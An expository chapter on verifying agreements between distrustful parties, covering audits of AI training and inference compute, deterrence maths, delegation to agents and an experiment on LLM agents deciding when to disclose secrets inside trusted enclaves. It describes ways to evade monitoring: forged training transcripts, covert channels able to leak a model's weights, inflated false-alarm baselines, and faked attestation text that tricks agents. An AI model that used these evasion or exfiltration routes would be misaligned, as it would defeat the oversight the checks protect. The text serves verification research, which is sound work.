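Joint construction requires both parties, or people and instruments they trust, to be at the same site when the parts arrive, throughout assembly, and during the transfer of assets. If the agreement covers later conduct and the original parties still exist, the machine needs continuous custody, like a warhead, for as long as the promise lasts.

A video link is no substitute, because if Rose builds the machine in her own building, Bill has to trust a camera that is also there. He could send a sealed camera with its own signing key, but she would have physical access to it, as the Soviet Union would have had to the American instruments in its boreholes.

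Bill could send a representative with the authority to accept or reject the machine. Over very long distances he would have little choice. If the site were ten light-years away, he would see each step ten years late, and an instruction to stop the work would take another ten years to arrive. Both he and Rose would then have to trust the representative.

The machine must also be able to control the assets. Caps can be brought to the site, and a party can hand over an account by giving the machine sole control of it, but the machine can control a distant factory only if Rose's staff there obey it. Parties who can exchange only messages can't use joint construction. They can use only cryptographic proofs, hash commitments, and deposits held by a network that both trust.

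## What can an audit achieve long after the act?

If Bill can't help build a joint machine or inspect Rose's own machine before the exchange, he can still arrange to check afterwards what hers did. Rose records what her machine does and gives Bill only a hash commitment to each piece of the record. Months or years later, he picks some of the hashes at random, and she has to show him the data behind them. The hashes keep her from rewriting the record in the meantime, and she has to keep every piece because she can't predict which ones he will pick.

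Rose keeps most of her secrets because Bill opens only a small part of the record. He can also use methods invented after she made it, so a cheat has to guess what future auditors will be able to find.

But a hash shows only that the record hasn't changed since Rose committed to it, and she could have committed to a false one. Bill also needs evidence that the record describes what her machine did. The usual test is a replay audit, which reruns a recorded computation to see whether it gives the recorded output.

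### Snapshots of a training run

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early scheme of this kind for rules about training large neural networks, such as a limit on total computation or a ban on certain data. Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps and runs on hundreds or thousands of AI chips for weeks or months.

In Shavit's scheme, firmware stops each chip at random moments and hashes the share of the weights that chip holds. If Rose could predict these moments, she could swap in harmless weights just before each one. The chip stores the hash, or signs it and sends it to a server that Bill trusts, while Rose keeps the weights themselves. She also keeps a transcript of the training run, which contains the data in the order she used it, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at regular intervals. At first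 Bill gets only hashes of the transcript.

Inspectors then choose chips at random and read the stored hashes. For each hash, Rose has to produce a transcript that leads to weights with that hash. Each chip's share of the weights contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different training runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same share. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the auditors choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeat only the steps between them. Small hardware effects make repeated runs diverge, so a result passes if it is close to the second checkpoint. The work takes place on an isolated group of chips that both sides trust, and Bill learns only whether the transcript passed and whether the run followed the rules.

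The smaller the forbidden training run, the more chips an inspector has to check. Suppose Rose owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough by Shavit's calculation to train a model with 280 billion weights. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the 314 will have taken at least one in the last 30 days. A random inspection then has about a 0.3% chance of finding an incriminating snapshot, and 771 inspections a year give a 90% chance of finding at least one. Training a model with a trillion weights would take about 4,000 chips for a year, so 60 inspections would give the same chance. Training a model the size of GPT-3, from 2020, would take only ten chips for a year, and the inspector would need about 24,300 inspections.

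Shavit also estimated the effort for the whole world, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an Nvidia H100. Catching a training run for a 280-billion-parameter model anywhere would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The scheme works only if the firmware on Rose's chips can be trusted. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage afterwards. The 2025 attacks on server processors make this less reassuring, because they targeted the connection between processor and memory and may not have left marks on the processor.

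Rose might also forge a transcript. Researchers have fooled earlier methods of checking training records, and Rose would have two advantages over the cheats those methods were designed to catch. She knows the true transcript, and she may be willing to use more computing on the forgery than on the training. Shavit leaves a provably secure check as an open problem, but suggests that Rose commit to her data and settings before training begins. She would then be committed before the snapshot exists, so she couldn't invent a history to fit it. Committing to the data in advance is harder when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

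### Recording what leaves the building

Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes recording at the cables instead of on the chips. The design is meant for rival states that each have world-class hackers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the recording device in more detail.

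Suppose Rose uses AI models in her data centre to answer customers' requests, and she has promised Bill to use only models on an agreed list. Guards, cameras and sensors ensure that data enters and leaves the monitored machines only through known cables.

1. A passive optical splitter on each cable copies the light passing through it. The copy goes to a small processor that belongs to Bill, which hashes the traffic in groups of packets without interpreting it.
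2. Only the hashes leave the building. A second splitter gives Rose a copy of everything Bill's processor sends. Her own computer hashes the same traffic, so she can confirm that he received the correct hashes and nothing else.
3. Rose stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request and answer.
4. Bill later chooses which hashes to open. He sends his choice over a one-way link into a sealed room inside Rose's data centre, and she supplies the data.
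5. The room contains at least three separate computers. Rose trusts one, Bill trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each checks the data against the hashes, replays the computation, and judges whether the rules allowed it.
6. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and Rose and Bill both see it. When nothing is wrong, it can be as short as the list of hashes that Bill asked about.

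If Rose can't supply the data, or the data doesn't match the hash, she fails the audit. If the replay gives a different output, either she described the computation falsely or something broke. If the three computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the two sides have to investigate.

This partly answers Stiennon's objection that a proof about a program proves nothing about the program that acts. Bill's hash comes from a message that left Rose's building. If the published program reproduces that message from the recorded input, Bill has evidence linking the program to an act, though only for machines behind the splitters.

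The recording also limits the damage Rose can do with physical access. Once Bill holds a hash, she gains nothing by taking the equipment apart. Before that, she could feed false traffic to his processor or run another cable past it. Cankaya therefore requires continuous physical monitoring and doesn't rely on seals or hardware keys alone.

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that using these devices to monitor a data centre's links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Monitoring the much heavier traffic between the machines inside would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, and would probably mean recording only random samples. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to capture and timestamp trades. But nobody has yet tested the whole system, and Cankaya and colleagues say specialists should try to break it before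 anyone relies on it.

### What both sides have to trust

Shavit's scheme needs a group of chips that both parties trust. Thirty years of work on nuclear information barriers produced no electronic system that satisfied both a host and an inspector, so Cankaya tries to do without trusted chips.

Cankaya's design can do this because Bill and Rose have different fears. Bill fears a false verdict. If Rose's computer passes a bad record, its result won't match the one from his own computer, and he gets no clean verdict. Rose fears a leak. She knows from her own computer what Bill's should send, and she can use the splitter to compare that with what it does send. Each side relies on its own processor and doesn't need to know what is inside the other's.

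Besides the intended bits, Bill's processor might send secret information in the exact timing of its light signals or in tiny changes of wavelength. Rose therefore passes the signals through her own gateway, which converts the light into an electrical signal and sends out fresh light on its own schedule. The gateway could alter Bill's hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to his processor for comparison.

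Rose could also hide messages in the parts of a network packet that a sender may fill in freely. A device called an active warden overwrites those parts. Where the new values must be unpredictable, the two sides generate them jointly using hash commitments, a method they could also use to pick a chip.

Both sides have to trust the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures around the equipment. These parts contain no logic that could secretly favour one side. The simplest splitter consists of glass fibres with their cores fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. If a proper examination would destroy a part, the two sides can replace it and take the old one to a laboratory.

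Each party also needs at least one computer that it can trust for its own purposes, and the processors that run large neural networks are too complex for that. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer give the work to a fast processor that nobody trusts. The simple computer passes on the input but withholds the recorded output, so the fast processor can't fake a match.

Some leaks remain. Bill's computer in the sealed room can reveal one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the two sides must agree on how many faults they will tolerate. According to Cankaya and colleagues, Rose can send about a thousand bits a day out of a large data centre by choosing when to stage hardware failures. That is far too little to smuggle out an AI model, but it would be plenty for a secret program that only has to tell Rose whether to hand over her cap.

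### How much of the record to open

Bill can use the earlier sampling formula to decide how many pieces to open. If 0.1% of Rose's outputs break the rules, 300 random checks have about a 26% chance of finding at least one violation. The chance rises to 95% with 3,000 checks and 99.99% with 9,000.

In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026), Bill can get an exact comparison by recomputing everything, but this takes as much computation as the original run. He can instead recompute a sample, which gives him only a probability of detection.

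An audit can rely on a very small sample. Cankaya also considers replacing the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs. In one example, a fleet of 200,000 processors answers about 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed for a model with 13 billion weights, another 100 processors could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. Bill would then check only one request in 1.6 million, but if every proof passes, he can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

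However, 0.028% of 17 billion is nearly five million requests, so random checks could still easily miss a single decisive act. If Rose promised that one decision would go a certain way, Bill should ask for the record of that decision rather than pick records at random. Cankaya's design allows this if he can identify the record from the manifest or from the time its hash arrived.

### When does punishment come too late?

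An audit next year won't give Bill his cap back. It protects him only if the prospect of it stops Rose from cheating now.

Cankaya relies on a condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied cheaters who want to stay hidden. A penalty deters such a cheater if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. A footnote in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the version open to comments, adds that the consequences have to come in time, but it doesn't specify how soon.

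Adding a discount factor to the condition gives an answer. The factor, written δ, is what a point one year from now is worth to Rose today. If δ is 0.95, she would accept 0.95 points now in place of one point next year. Write G for what she gains by cheating, L for the penalty, p for the probability that Bill detects the cheating and imposes the penalty, and t for the number of years until he does. A penalty of L in t years feels to her like δᵗL today, so the audit deters her when

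G < p × δᵗ × L.

Suppose G is 10, L is 100, p is 0.9 and δ is 0.95. With no delay, the expected penalty is 90, nine times the gain. Each year of delay reduces it by 5%, so deterrence ends when 0.95ᵗ falls to 1/9. Taking logarithms gives t = ln 9 / ln(1/0.95), or about 43 years.

| What changes | Longest delay that still deters Rose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 years |
| The probability p falls from 0.9 to 0.26 | 19 years |
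| The gain rises from 10 to 50 | 11 years |
| The penalty rises from 100 to 1,000 | 88 years |
| The yearly factor falls from 0.95 to 0.8 | 10 years |
| The yearly factor rises from 0.95 to 0.99 | 219 years |

Rose's patience matters more than the size of the penalty. Making the penalty ten times as large adds 45 years, while raising her yearly discount factor to 0.99 adds 176 years. Bill has to guess her discount factor, and she has a reason to seem more patient than she is.

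The calculation assumes that Rose collects her gain once. If cheating earns her 10 points every year until the audit, a later audit both raises her total gain and reduces the weight of the penalty. With the other figures unchanged, the audit then deters her only if it comes within a little over seven years.

Bill can do much better by spreading out his checks. Suppose 0.1% of Rose's old outputs broke the rules and he can make 9,000 checks over 30 years. If he saves them all for the end, he will almost certainly catch her, but a penalty of 100 that far away is worth only about 21 to her today. If he makes 300 fresh checks at the end of every year, he has a 26% chance of catching her each time, and penalties in the early years are discounted the least. The expected penalty is then worth about 83 today.

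Uncertainty about the date also helps him. If Rose knows the audit will come in 50 years, the expected penalty feels to her like about 7, which is less than her gain of 10. If the audit is equally likely to come in 10 years or 90, the average delay is still 50 years, but the expected penalty feels like about 27. The chance of an early audit raises the expected penalty more than the chance of a late one lowers it.

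### Where the formula fails

The formula treats the gain and the penalty as separate, but some gains prevent punishment. If Rose hides missiles and wins a war with them, Bill may have no government left to punish her. If successful cheating has a 90% chance of leaving Bill unable to punish her, the expected penalty falls from 90 to 9 before any discounting, which is less than her gain of 10. Raising the penalty helps little if cheating makes her almost certain to escape it. Bill has to find this kind of cheating before it succeeds, or divide the agreement into small instalments.

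Records can also be lost. In Cankaya's design, Rose keeps the data, and over 40 years disks fail, companies move and buildings burn. If missing data carried a smaller penalty than a violation, a cheat would get rid of the incriminating files. Bill therefore has to treat missing data at least as severely as a violation, which is hard on honest parties. If an honest Rose loses one record in a thousand, an audit of 300 records has a 26% chance of finding one missing, the same chance it had of finding a violation. She can reduce the risk by storing several copies. Cankaya rules out letting confidential data leave the building even in encrypted form, so Bill cannot keep a copy under that design.

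A hash function might also become insecure over such a long time. If someone finds a practical way to make two files with the same hash, Rose could use it to replace the original record. The parties can guard against this by hashing everything with two unrelated functions, and by committing to the stored data again with a newer function while the old one is still secure.

One of the parties may also no longer exist by the time of the audit. The formula can account for the risk that the agreement collapses or Bill's side ceases to exist. If that risk is 2% each year, the yearly factor falls from 0.95 to about 0.93, and deterrence ends after 31 years instead of 43. Rose's own disappearance is harder to account for. A company may dissolve, or a government may fall and leave its successor to face the penalty. That penalty deters Rose from cheating only if she cares about the successor.

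A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that deterrence assumes an adversary that cares what happens after it is caught. An AI system may not care even if its owner does, and such a system could cheat through permitted channels with traffic that matches all its hashes.

Signal travel can take up most of the available time. Suppose Rose is ten light-years away and cheats in year 0. Her hashes reach Bill in year 10, his choice of records reaches her in year 20, and the data reaches him in year 30. Any penalty he sends arrives in year 40. With the original figures, that is just within the 43-year limit, but at eleven light-years the penalty would arrive in year 44, which is too late. They could save 20 years by drawing the sample from a random source near Rose that she can't predict or influence. She would send the hashes first and then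 the chosen records, without waiting for Bill to reply.

Bill may also have to wait because nobody yet knows how to do the check. He might want an efficient zero-knowledge proof for a type of computation that today's systems can't handle. Keeping the record lets him check later if someone finds a method. But Bill can't prove that anyone will, and if Rose thinks nobody will, she will ignore the threat of a later audit.

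### Machines that are not on the list

Replay audits can find violations only in recorded traffic. One critic of Cankaya's draft objected that it needs a chip-tracking system that both sides trust, since a government working with its own companies might build a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this is very important but left it outside the design, treating the problem as more political than technical.

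Shavit proposes a register of who owns every AI chip. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at 14 nm or below, so inspectors could count new chips there and follow them to their owners. Inspectors would later ask to see randomly chosen chips from the register. The register wouldn't cover chips sold before it began, or ordinary computers, which are enough for a short program.

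Another critic argued that the audit itself would push work onto unmonitored machines. If monitored machines become slow and expensive, both honest users and cheats have a reason to avoid them. The strength of that incentive depends largely on how much slower and more expensive it is to make computations repeatable.

### Replays that don't match exactly

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total stays at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs, so an honest replay can give slightly different results from the original.

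Bill could accept results that are nearly the same. *DiFR* (2025) found that after 300 words or word fragments of output, a statistical test can almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy whose weights are compressed to four bits. Such a test works well against a provider who secretly substitutes a cheaper model.

Rose could still hide messages in the differences that the audit tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that even with a good statistical check, she could hide about 0.1 bits in each word fragment of output. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 processors working at full capacity could leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

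*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested whether the tolerance is necessary when a trained model is answering requests. The experiments ran two common, unmodified software packages on several types of Nvidia processor. Repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit when the processor type, the software versions, the number format, the division of work between processors and the number of requests handled together all stayed the same. Results also matched across different processors of the same type.

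The exception was a routine, used for some compressed models, in which parallel parts of the processor add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Qwen 3 8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, gave different results with that routine and identical results with another. Most of the conditions are fixed in advance, so during operation Rose only has to record the number of requests in each batch. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced every rounding decision in a full pass through the smaller Qwen 3 4B. The program is still slow, but it would be valuable in a late audit, when the original chips may no longer exist.

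A critic of the draft replied that exact repetition has to hold for every part of the software at once, and that any update could break it. After Cankaya pointed to these results, the critic accepted that models answering requests were less of a problem than expected, but maintained that training is harder. Each training step depends on all earlier steps, so the critic thought that spot checks that take little computation were impossible. Shavit's checkpoints do allow spot checks, but Rose has to store many copies of a very large model and Bill has to accept approximate matches. Cankaya suggests starting with audits of how people use finished models, and testing newly trained models directly until training audits are ready.

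### False alarms that hide cheating

Some of the checks leave little room for argument, such as whether a file matches its hash or a model is on the approved list. But an agreement may also forbid certain uses, such as secret propaganda campaigns, and somebody then has to judge what a conversation was for. Cankaya would give this task to AI inspectors in the sealed room. Critics expect them to raise many false alarms, which would teach Bill to ignore alarms.

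Suppose Bill makes 10,000 checks a day and 0.1% of honest requests set off an alarm. He gets about ten false alarms a day, often three or more above or below that. If Rose breaks the rules in another 0.02% of requests, she adds about two alarms a day, which he won't notice. If he follows up only one alarm in ten, the chance of punishing a violation falls from 0.9 to 0.09. The penalty of 100 then has an expected value of 9, which doesn't deter a gain of 10 even without delay.

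Keeping the record helps Bill here. After 100 days he would expect about 1,000 false alarms, with a typical variation of about 32, but he would see about 1,200 alarms, which is very unlikely to be chance. But he has to know the honest rate, and Rose could raise it beforehand by setting off harmless alarms while the two sides are measuring it.

He also can't tell from a large total which alarms were real. Cankaya proposes testing the system thoroughly to learn what causes false alarms, and agreeing on a series of closer investigations that always ends by attributing the alarm to either a technical fault or cheating. The draft doesn't yet specify those investigations, and one critic called this its least developed part. The objection is much weaker against a list of approved models than against a ban on certain uses, so two parties with little trust would do better to agree on a list.

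### Training across several sites

The design works best when a computation happens behind one set of monitored cables. If Rose trains a model in two data centres, enormous amounts of data pass between them, and Bill may wonder whether some of it goes to a third site. A reader of the draft suggested monitoring both sites and requiring the hashes of the traffic leaving one to match those of the traffic entering the other.

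Cankaya thought this could work if Bill sampled the links at random without letting Rose know which ones he was recording or when. Each site would be treated separately, and Rose would have to explain everything that entered or left it. Cankaya also expects very large data centres to make training across sites unnecessary, whereas Harack and colleagues assumed that it would become more common. If it does, undeclared sites will also be harder to find.

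### Referees and deposits

When Bill's replay contradicts Rose's record, a referee can settle the dispute without repeating the whole computation. In refereed recomputation, two computers run the same program and commit to a hash of their memory after every step. If their final results differ, the referee compares their hashes at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the second half; if they don't, it is in the first half. The referee keeps halving the range until one step remains, which takes 20 rounds for a computation of about a million steps. The referee then runs that step to see which computer got it wrong.

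At least one of the two computers has to be honest, because if both give the same false answer, the case never reaches the referee. Honest computers also have to produce results that match to the last bit, or the referee will treat a rounding difference as a false answer from one of them. Cankaya points to Verde, a system that fixes the order of additions so that language models give identical results on different Nvidia processors.

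Refereed recomputation requires every computation to be run twice, even when nobody cheats. Deposits with a challenge period avoid this. Rose runs the program once, publishes the result and places a deposit in a smart contract. Anyone who has the input can repeat the work and object within an agreed time, say a week. The contract then uses the referee's procedure to decide who is right, and the loser forfeits money. If nobody objects, the result becomes final and Rose gets her deposit back.

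This is cheaper, but it works only if somebody checks. If a check costs 1 point and an observer who exposes a false result receives a deposit of 11 points, checking is worthwhile only if the observer thinks Rose cheats more than 1 time in 11. The earlier problem of costly observation therefore returns. Bill has his own stake in the result, so he should check at random himself or pay someone to do so.

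If the challenge period lasts a week, Bill can rely on the result soon, but he cannot use evidence that turns up ten years later. A longer period preserves the threat of a challenge but ties up Rose's money for longer.

A deposit can make up for a long delay if it earns interest. If Rose discounts the future by a factor of 0.95 a year, a deposit that grows by about 5.3% a year keeps its present value to her, so the threat of losing it in 43 years deters her as much as the threat of losing it today. If she gains 10 by cheating and has a 90% chance of losing the deposit when she does, an initial deposit of a little over 11 deters her however long the audit takes. The deposit also remains available to Bill if Rose no longer exists. But they must find someone who will hold the money for decades, pay that rate of interest, and still exist when the deposit is due.

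## How can a party show that its negotiating agent is faithful?

Audits and deposits can hold Rose to a deal, but an agent may make the deal for her. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of salespeople representing sellers, lawyers representing buyers and sports agents representing athletes. An AI system can do the same job. Bill then has to find out whether the agent follows the instructions that Rose, its principal, says she gave it, and whether Rose will honour what the agent agrees to.

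Whether an agent follows its announced instructions is a separate question from whether its owner honors the deals it makes. Suppose Rose announces that her agent will swap caps with anyone who offers. If she has secretly told it to take Bill's cap and leave, the agent isn't following the announced instructions. If the agent agrees to the swap and Rose then refuses to unlock the drawer that holds her red cap, the agent has followed the announced instructions, but Bill still doesn't have the cap.

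Whether Bill needs to know the instructions Rose gave her agent depends on the deal. If the caps change hands as soon as they agree, he can ignore the instructions, because he will see whether he gets the red cap. He needs to know them if Rose uses them to bargain, for instance by claiming that her agent may not pay more than $16,000 for a house. He also needs to know them if the deal is a promise about how the agent will behave next year.

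### Why hire an agent with different goals?

A principal can sometimes do better by hiring an agent whose goals differ from her own, which economists call strategic delegation. Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied it in firms whose owners hire managers.

Suppose Bill and Rose own the only two cap factories in a town. A cap costs $1 to make, and its price in dollars is 13 minus the number of caps on sale, in thousands. Each owner chooses how many to make without seeing the other's choice. If both care only about profit, each makes 4,000 caps, the price is $5, and each earns $16,000.

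Now Rose hires a manager and shows Bill the contract. It pays the manager a small share of the sum of her profit and $3 for every cap he sells. The manager will make more caps than Rose would have, so Bill does best to make fewer. Rose's factory makes 6,000 caps and Bill's makes 3,000, and the price falls to $4. Ignoring the manager's share, Rose earns $18,000 and Bill earns $9,000.

Bill can hire a manager too. If each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's, both bonuses are $2.40 a cap. Each factory then makes 4,800 caps and earns $11,520, so both owners are worse off than if neither had hired a manager. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) makes a similar comparison for n firms. Without managers, each firm earns (a − c)²/(n + 1)², where a is the price at which nobody would buy and c is the cost of one unit. All the firms would prefer this to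 delegation.

Delegation can also help both sides. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) with showing that players who act through agents can reach many outcomes they could not reach by playing once themselves. In the cap game, Bill and Rose could each promise an agent a fee payable only if both caps change hands. If Rose instead hires an agent whom she pays to keep her cap, Bill's agent sees that he can't earn his fee and has no reason to hand over Bill's cap. The contracts serve the same purpose as programs that read each other, and they must also be visible.

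The agents may pursue their own interests. *Game Manipulators* (2023) points out that economists had studied which contract is best for the principal, but not how much the agents themselves could profit from such contracts.

### When nobody can see the instructions

Bill made fewer caps because he had seen the manager's contract. Suppose Rose can secretly replace that contract. If Bill makes 3,000 caps, she earns the most by making 4,500, which brings her $20,250 instead of $18,000, so she would cancel the bonus. Bill would expect this, and both would go back to making 4,000 each. A published program has the same weakness if the program that actually negotiates may be a different one.

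Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that secret contracts cannot serve as commitments if the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an agent to do his job. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they do, terms that a principal includes only to motivate an agent, or to share risk with him, may also commit the agent in his dealings with others. For example, if salespeople won't work hard without a commission, Bill can expect Rose's salesman to be on commission without seeing the contract.

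Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, found that delegation can help even when the other side can't observe it and the principals could have played for themselves. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or instructions, whether the players meet repeatedly, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, contrasted this result with Katz's objection. They thought the intuition behind the objection might be convincing, but that the formal analysis was not obvious.

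Fershtman and Kalai used an ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split and the other can only accept or refuse. Suppose Rose has to offer Bill a share of $100, and both get nothing if he refuses. Bill tells his agent to refuse anything below $60. If Rose expects this, she offers $60 and the agent accepts. Since the agent never has to refuse, Bill gains nothing by secretly withdrawing the instruction.

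But Bill has no strong reason to give the instruction either. If Rose might offer $50 by mistake, he would do better to let his agent accept it. A small chance that Rose sees the instruction can make the strict one the better choice. Suppose that chance is 10%, and that she offers $60 whenever she doesn't see it. With the strict instruction, Bill always gets $60. If he tells his agent to accept anything, he averages about $54, because Rose offers him almost nothing when she sees that instruction.

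A promise needs much more visibility than this threat, because the agent has to carry it out every time. In the cap game, if Bill cooperates, Rose gets 3 when her agent hands over her cap and 5 when she has secretly told it not to. If Bill has a chance q of seeing that instruction and keeping his own cap, Rose averages 5 − 4q by cheating. He therefore needs at least a 50% chance of seeing it to deter her.

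Bill may not even know whether Rose has delegated the decision. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an ultimatum experiment in which the proposer could leave the decision to a third person, and the responder couldn't check who had made it. A significant number of proposers decided for themselves but claimed to have delegated, which let them blame the third person for the split.

### Selling an idea that the buyer could steal

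One way to ensure that both principals honour a deal is to let their agents carry it out as soon as they agree. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the sale of an idea. If Rose describes her invention to Bill, he can use it without paying, and if she doesn't, he won't invest. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Richard Nelson identified this problem around 1960. Patents and non-disclosure agreements give Rose a claim only after Bill has misused the idea, and she has to discover and prove the misuse.

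Suppose Rose has an idea worth $1 million if Bill invests and $400,000 if she develops it alone. In the model of Stephenson and colleagues, without protection she reveals nothing and makes $400,000, while Bill gets nothing. They propose an NDAI agreement, in which AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

1. Bill gives his agent a budget, and Rose gives hers the idea.
2. Rose's agent shows the idea to Bill's agent, which judges what it is worth.
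3. The agents bargain over a price, and each then signals that it accepts or wants to leave.
4. If both accept, the TEE releases the idea to Bill and the payment to Rose. If either leaves or time runs out, the TEE erases the session.

Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from trade equally. Bill's investment adds $600,000, so Rose gets her $400,000 plus half of that gain. Bill therefore pays $700,000 and gains $300,000. In general, if Rose could get a fraction α of the value alone, the price is θ = (1 + α)/2 of the value. Both sides do better than they would without the TEE, so both agree to use it, and Rose gives her agent the whole idea.

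Neither principal can back out after the agents agree, because the idea and the payment are exchanged at the same time. Bill also doesn't need to know what Rose told her agent, since his own agent has examined the idea. But the TEE can enforce only what it holds. If Rose also promises to spend a year helping Bill develop the invention, he needs another way to make her keep that promise.

Rose could instead use zero-knowledge proofs to show that her invention has certain properties without revealing it. Stephenson and colleagues object that Bill might ask about the wrong properties. If he wants a forklift, he could get a valid proof that the invention lifts 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, but an elephant might also meet that description. The proof can also reveal valuable information, because competitors benefit from learning that a problem has a solution.

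### How valuable a secret can the TEE protect?

Since attackers can break into TEEs, Stephenson and colleagues would encrypt the idea and divide the key among several TEE providers, so that at least k of them would have to collude to steal it. Write V for the idea's value, q for the chance that k colluding providers get caught, and C for what each then loses. Collusion doesn't pay if (1 − q) × V/k is at most q × C, so the idea is safe as long as

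V ≤ k × q × C/(1 − q).

Their example has five providers, any three of which could steal the idea, with a 4.4% chance of being caught. The limit is then about 0.138 × C. They assume that a provider caught stealing would lose its entire TEE business, so C is about $7.5 billion and the limit is about $1 billion. They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc".

The result depends heavily on how likely a conspiracy is to be discovered. The 4.4% comes from a 0.5% chance of discovering a single breach and the assumption that larger conspiracies are much easier to discover. If each of the three breaches had an independent 0.5% chance of discovery, the limit would fall to about $340 million.

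If the idea is worth more than the limit, Rose reveals only part of it. With an idea worth $3 billion and a limit of $1 billion, she would give her agent a part worth $1 billion and keep the rest secret. Both sides still gain compared with no deal. This works only if the idea can be divided into parts that have value on their own, unlike a recipe with one secret ingredient.

The limit is also much lower if Bill hosts the only machine. With a 0.5% chance of discovery, the idea is safe only if it is worth less than about 1/200 of what he would lose if caught. If he would lose $10 million, Rose shouldn't entrust the machine with an idea worth more than about $50,000. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding evidence that the machine is in a guarded data centre.

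### Limiting the damage from a bad agent

The agents may also make mistakes. Stephenson and colleagues suppose that Bill's agent aims for the right price but misses by a random amount, and is equally likely to offer too little or too much. Rose's agent refuses every offer below the right price, so half of the deals fail. When the offer is too high, Bill overpays, but his agent can't spend more than its budget, which he sets at the right price for the most valuable idea Rose might have.

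Suppose Rose's idea could be worth anything up to $1 million and she could get 20% of its value on her own, so the right price is 60% of its value. Without a budget, Bill loses money on average once his agent's errors can exceed $400,000. With a budget of $600,000, he still breaks even when the errors can be as large as $600,000.

The budget helps less if Rose has better alternatives. If she could get 40% of the value alone, the budget raises the error Bill can tolerate only from $300,000 to about $360,000. Stephenson and colleagues emphasise that he can tolerate errors larger than the value of the best possible idea, but in their model this is true only if Rose could get no more than about 10% of the value alone.

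Budgets also make strategic delegation possible again. If Bill gives his agent only $450,000 and Rose knows it, she may accept that amount for her $1 million idea, since she would make only $400,000 alone. Stephenson and colleagues consider this tactic risky for Bill because inventors with better alternatives would walk away, and Rose's agent could respond by offering only part of the idea.

### Can an AI agent tell when it is safe to talk?

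An NDAI agreement works only if Rose's agent reveals the idea when the machine is secure and withholds it when the machine is not. An agent built on a language model gets information about the machine it runs on only from the text it receives.

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) grew out of work on the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances. Bottazzi and Park expected AI players to form more alliances if they could negotiate under an NDAI arrangement, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones. The researchers suspected that the models couldn't tell a protected setting from an unprotected one, so they designed an experiment to test how models respond to evidence of protection.

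Ten language models each acted as a seller's agent for ten inventions under four conditions, with five runs of each combination, or 2,000 runs in all. In every run, a buyer's agent asked for full technical details and the seller's agent wrote one reply. Another model scored how much of the secret detail the reply contained, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The table gives the mean scores for all ten models and for three of them.

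| What the seller's agent was told | All ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no TEE, and messages may leak | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.629 | 0.587 |
| It is running in a TEE | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.750 | 0.894 |
| It is running in a TEE, and the attestation passes | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.219 | 0.926 |
| It is running in a TEE, and the attestation fails | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.437 |

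An unsupported claim that the agent was in a TEE raised average disclosure by almost half. Adding a passing attestation made little difference on average, but only because seven models revealed more and three revealed less. A failing attestation reduced disclosure in all ten.

Bottazzi and Park simulated the TEE by running the agents on ordinary servers and having the attestation tool return a prepared text. With a real TEE, they could not have read the replies to score them. The simulation also shows that anyone who controls the text an agent receives can deceive it with a false report that the attestation passed. The models' caution after a failed attestation does not protect against this deception.

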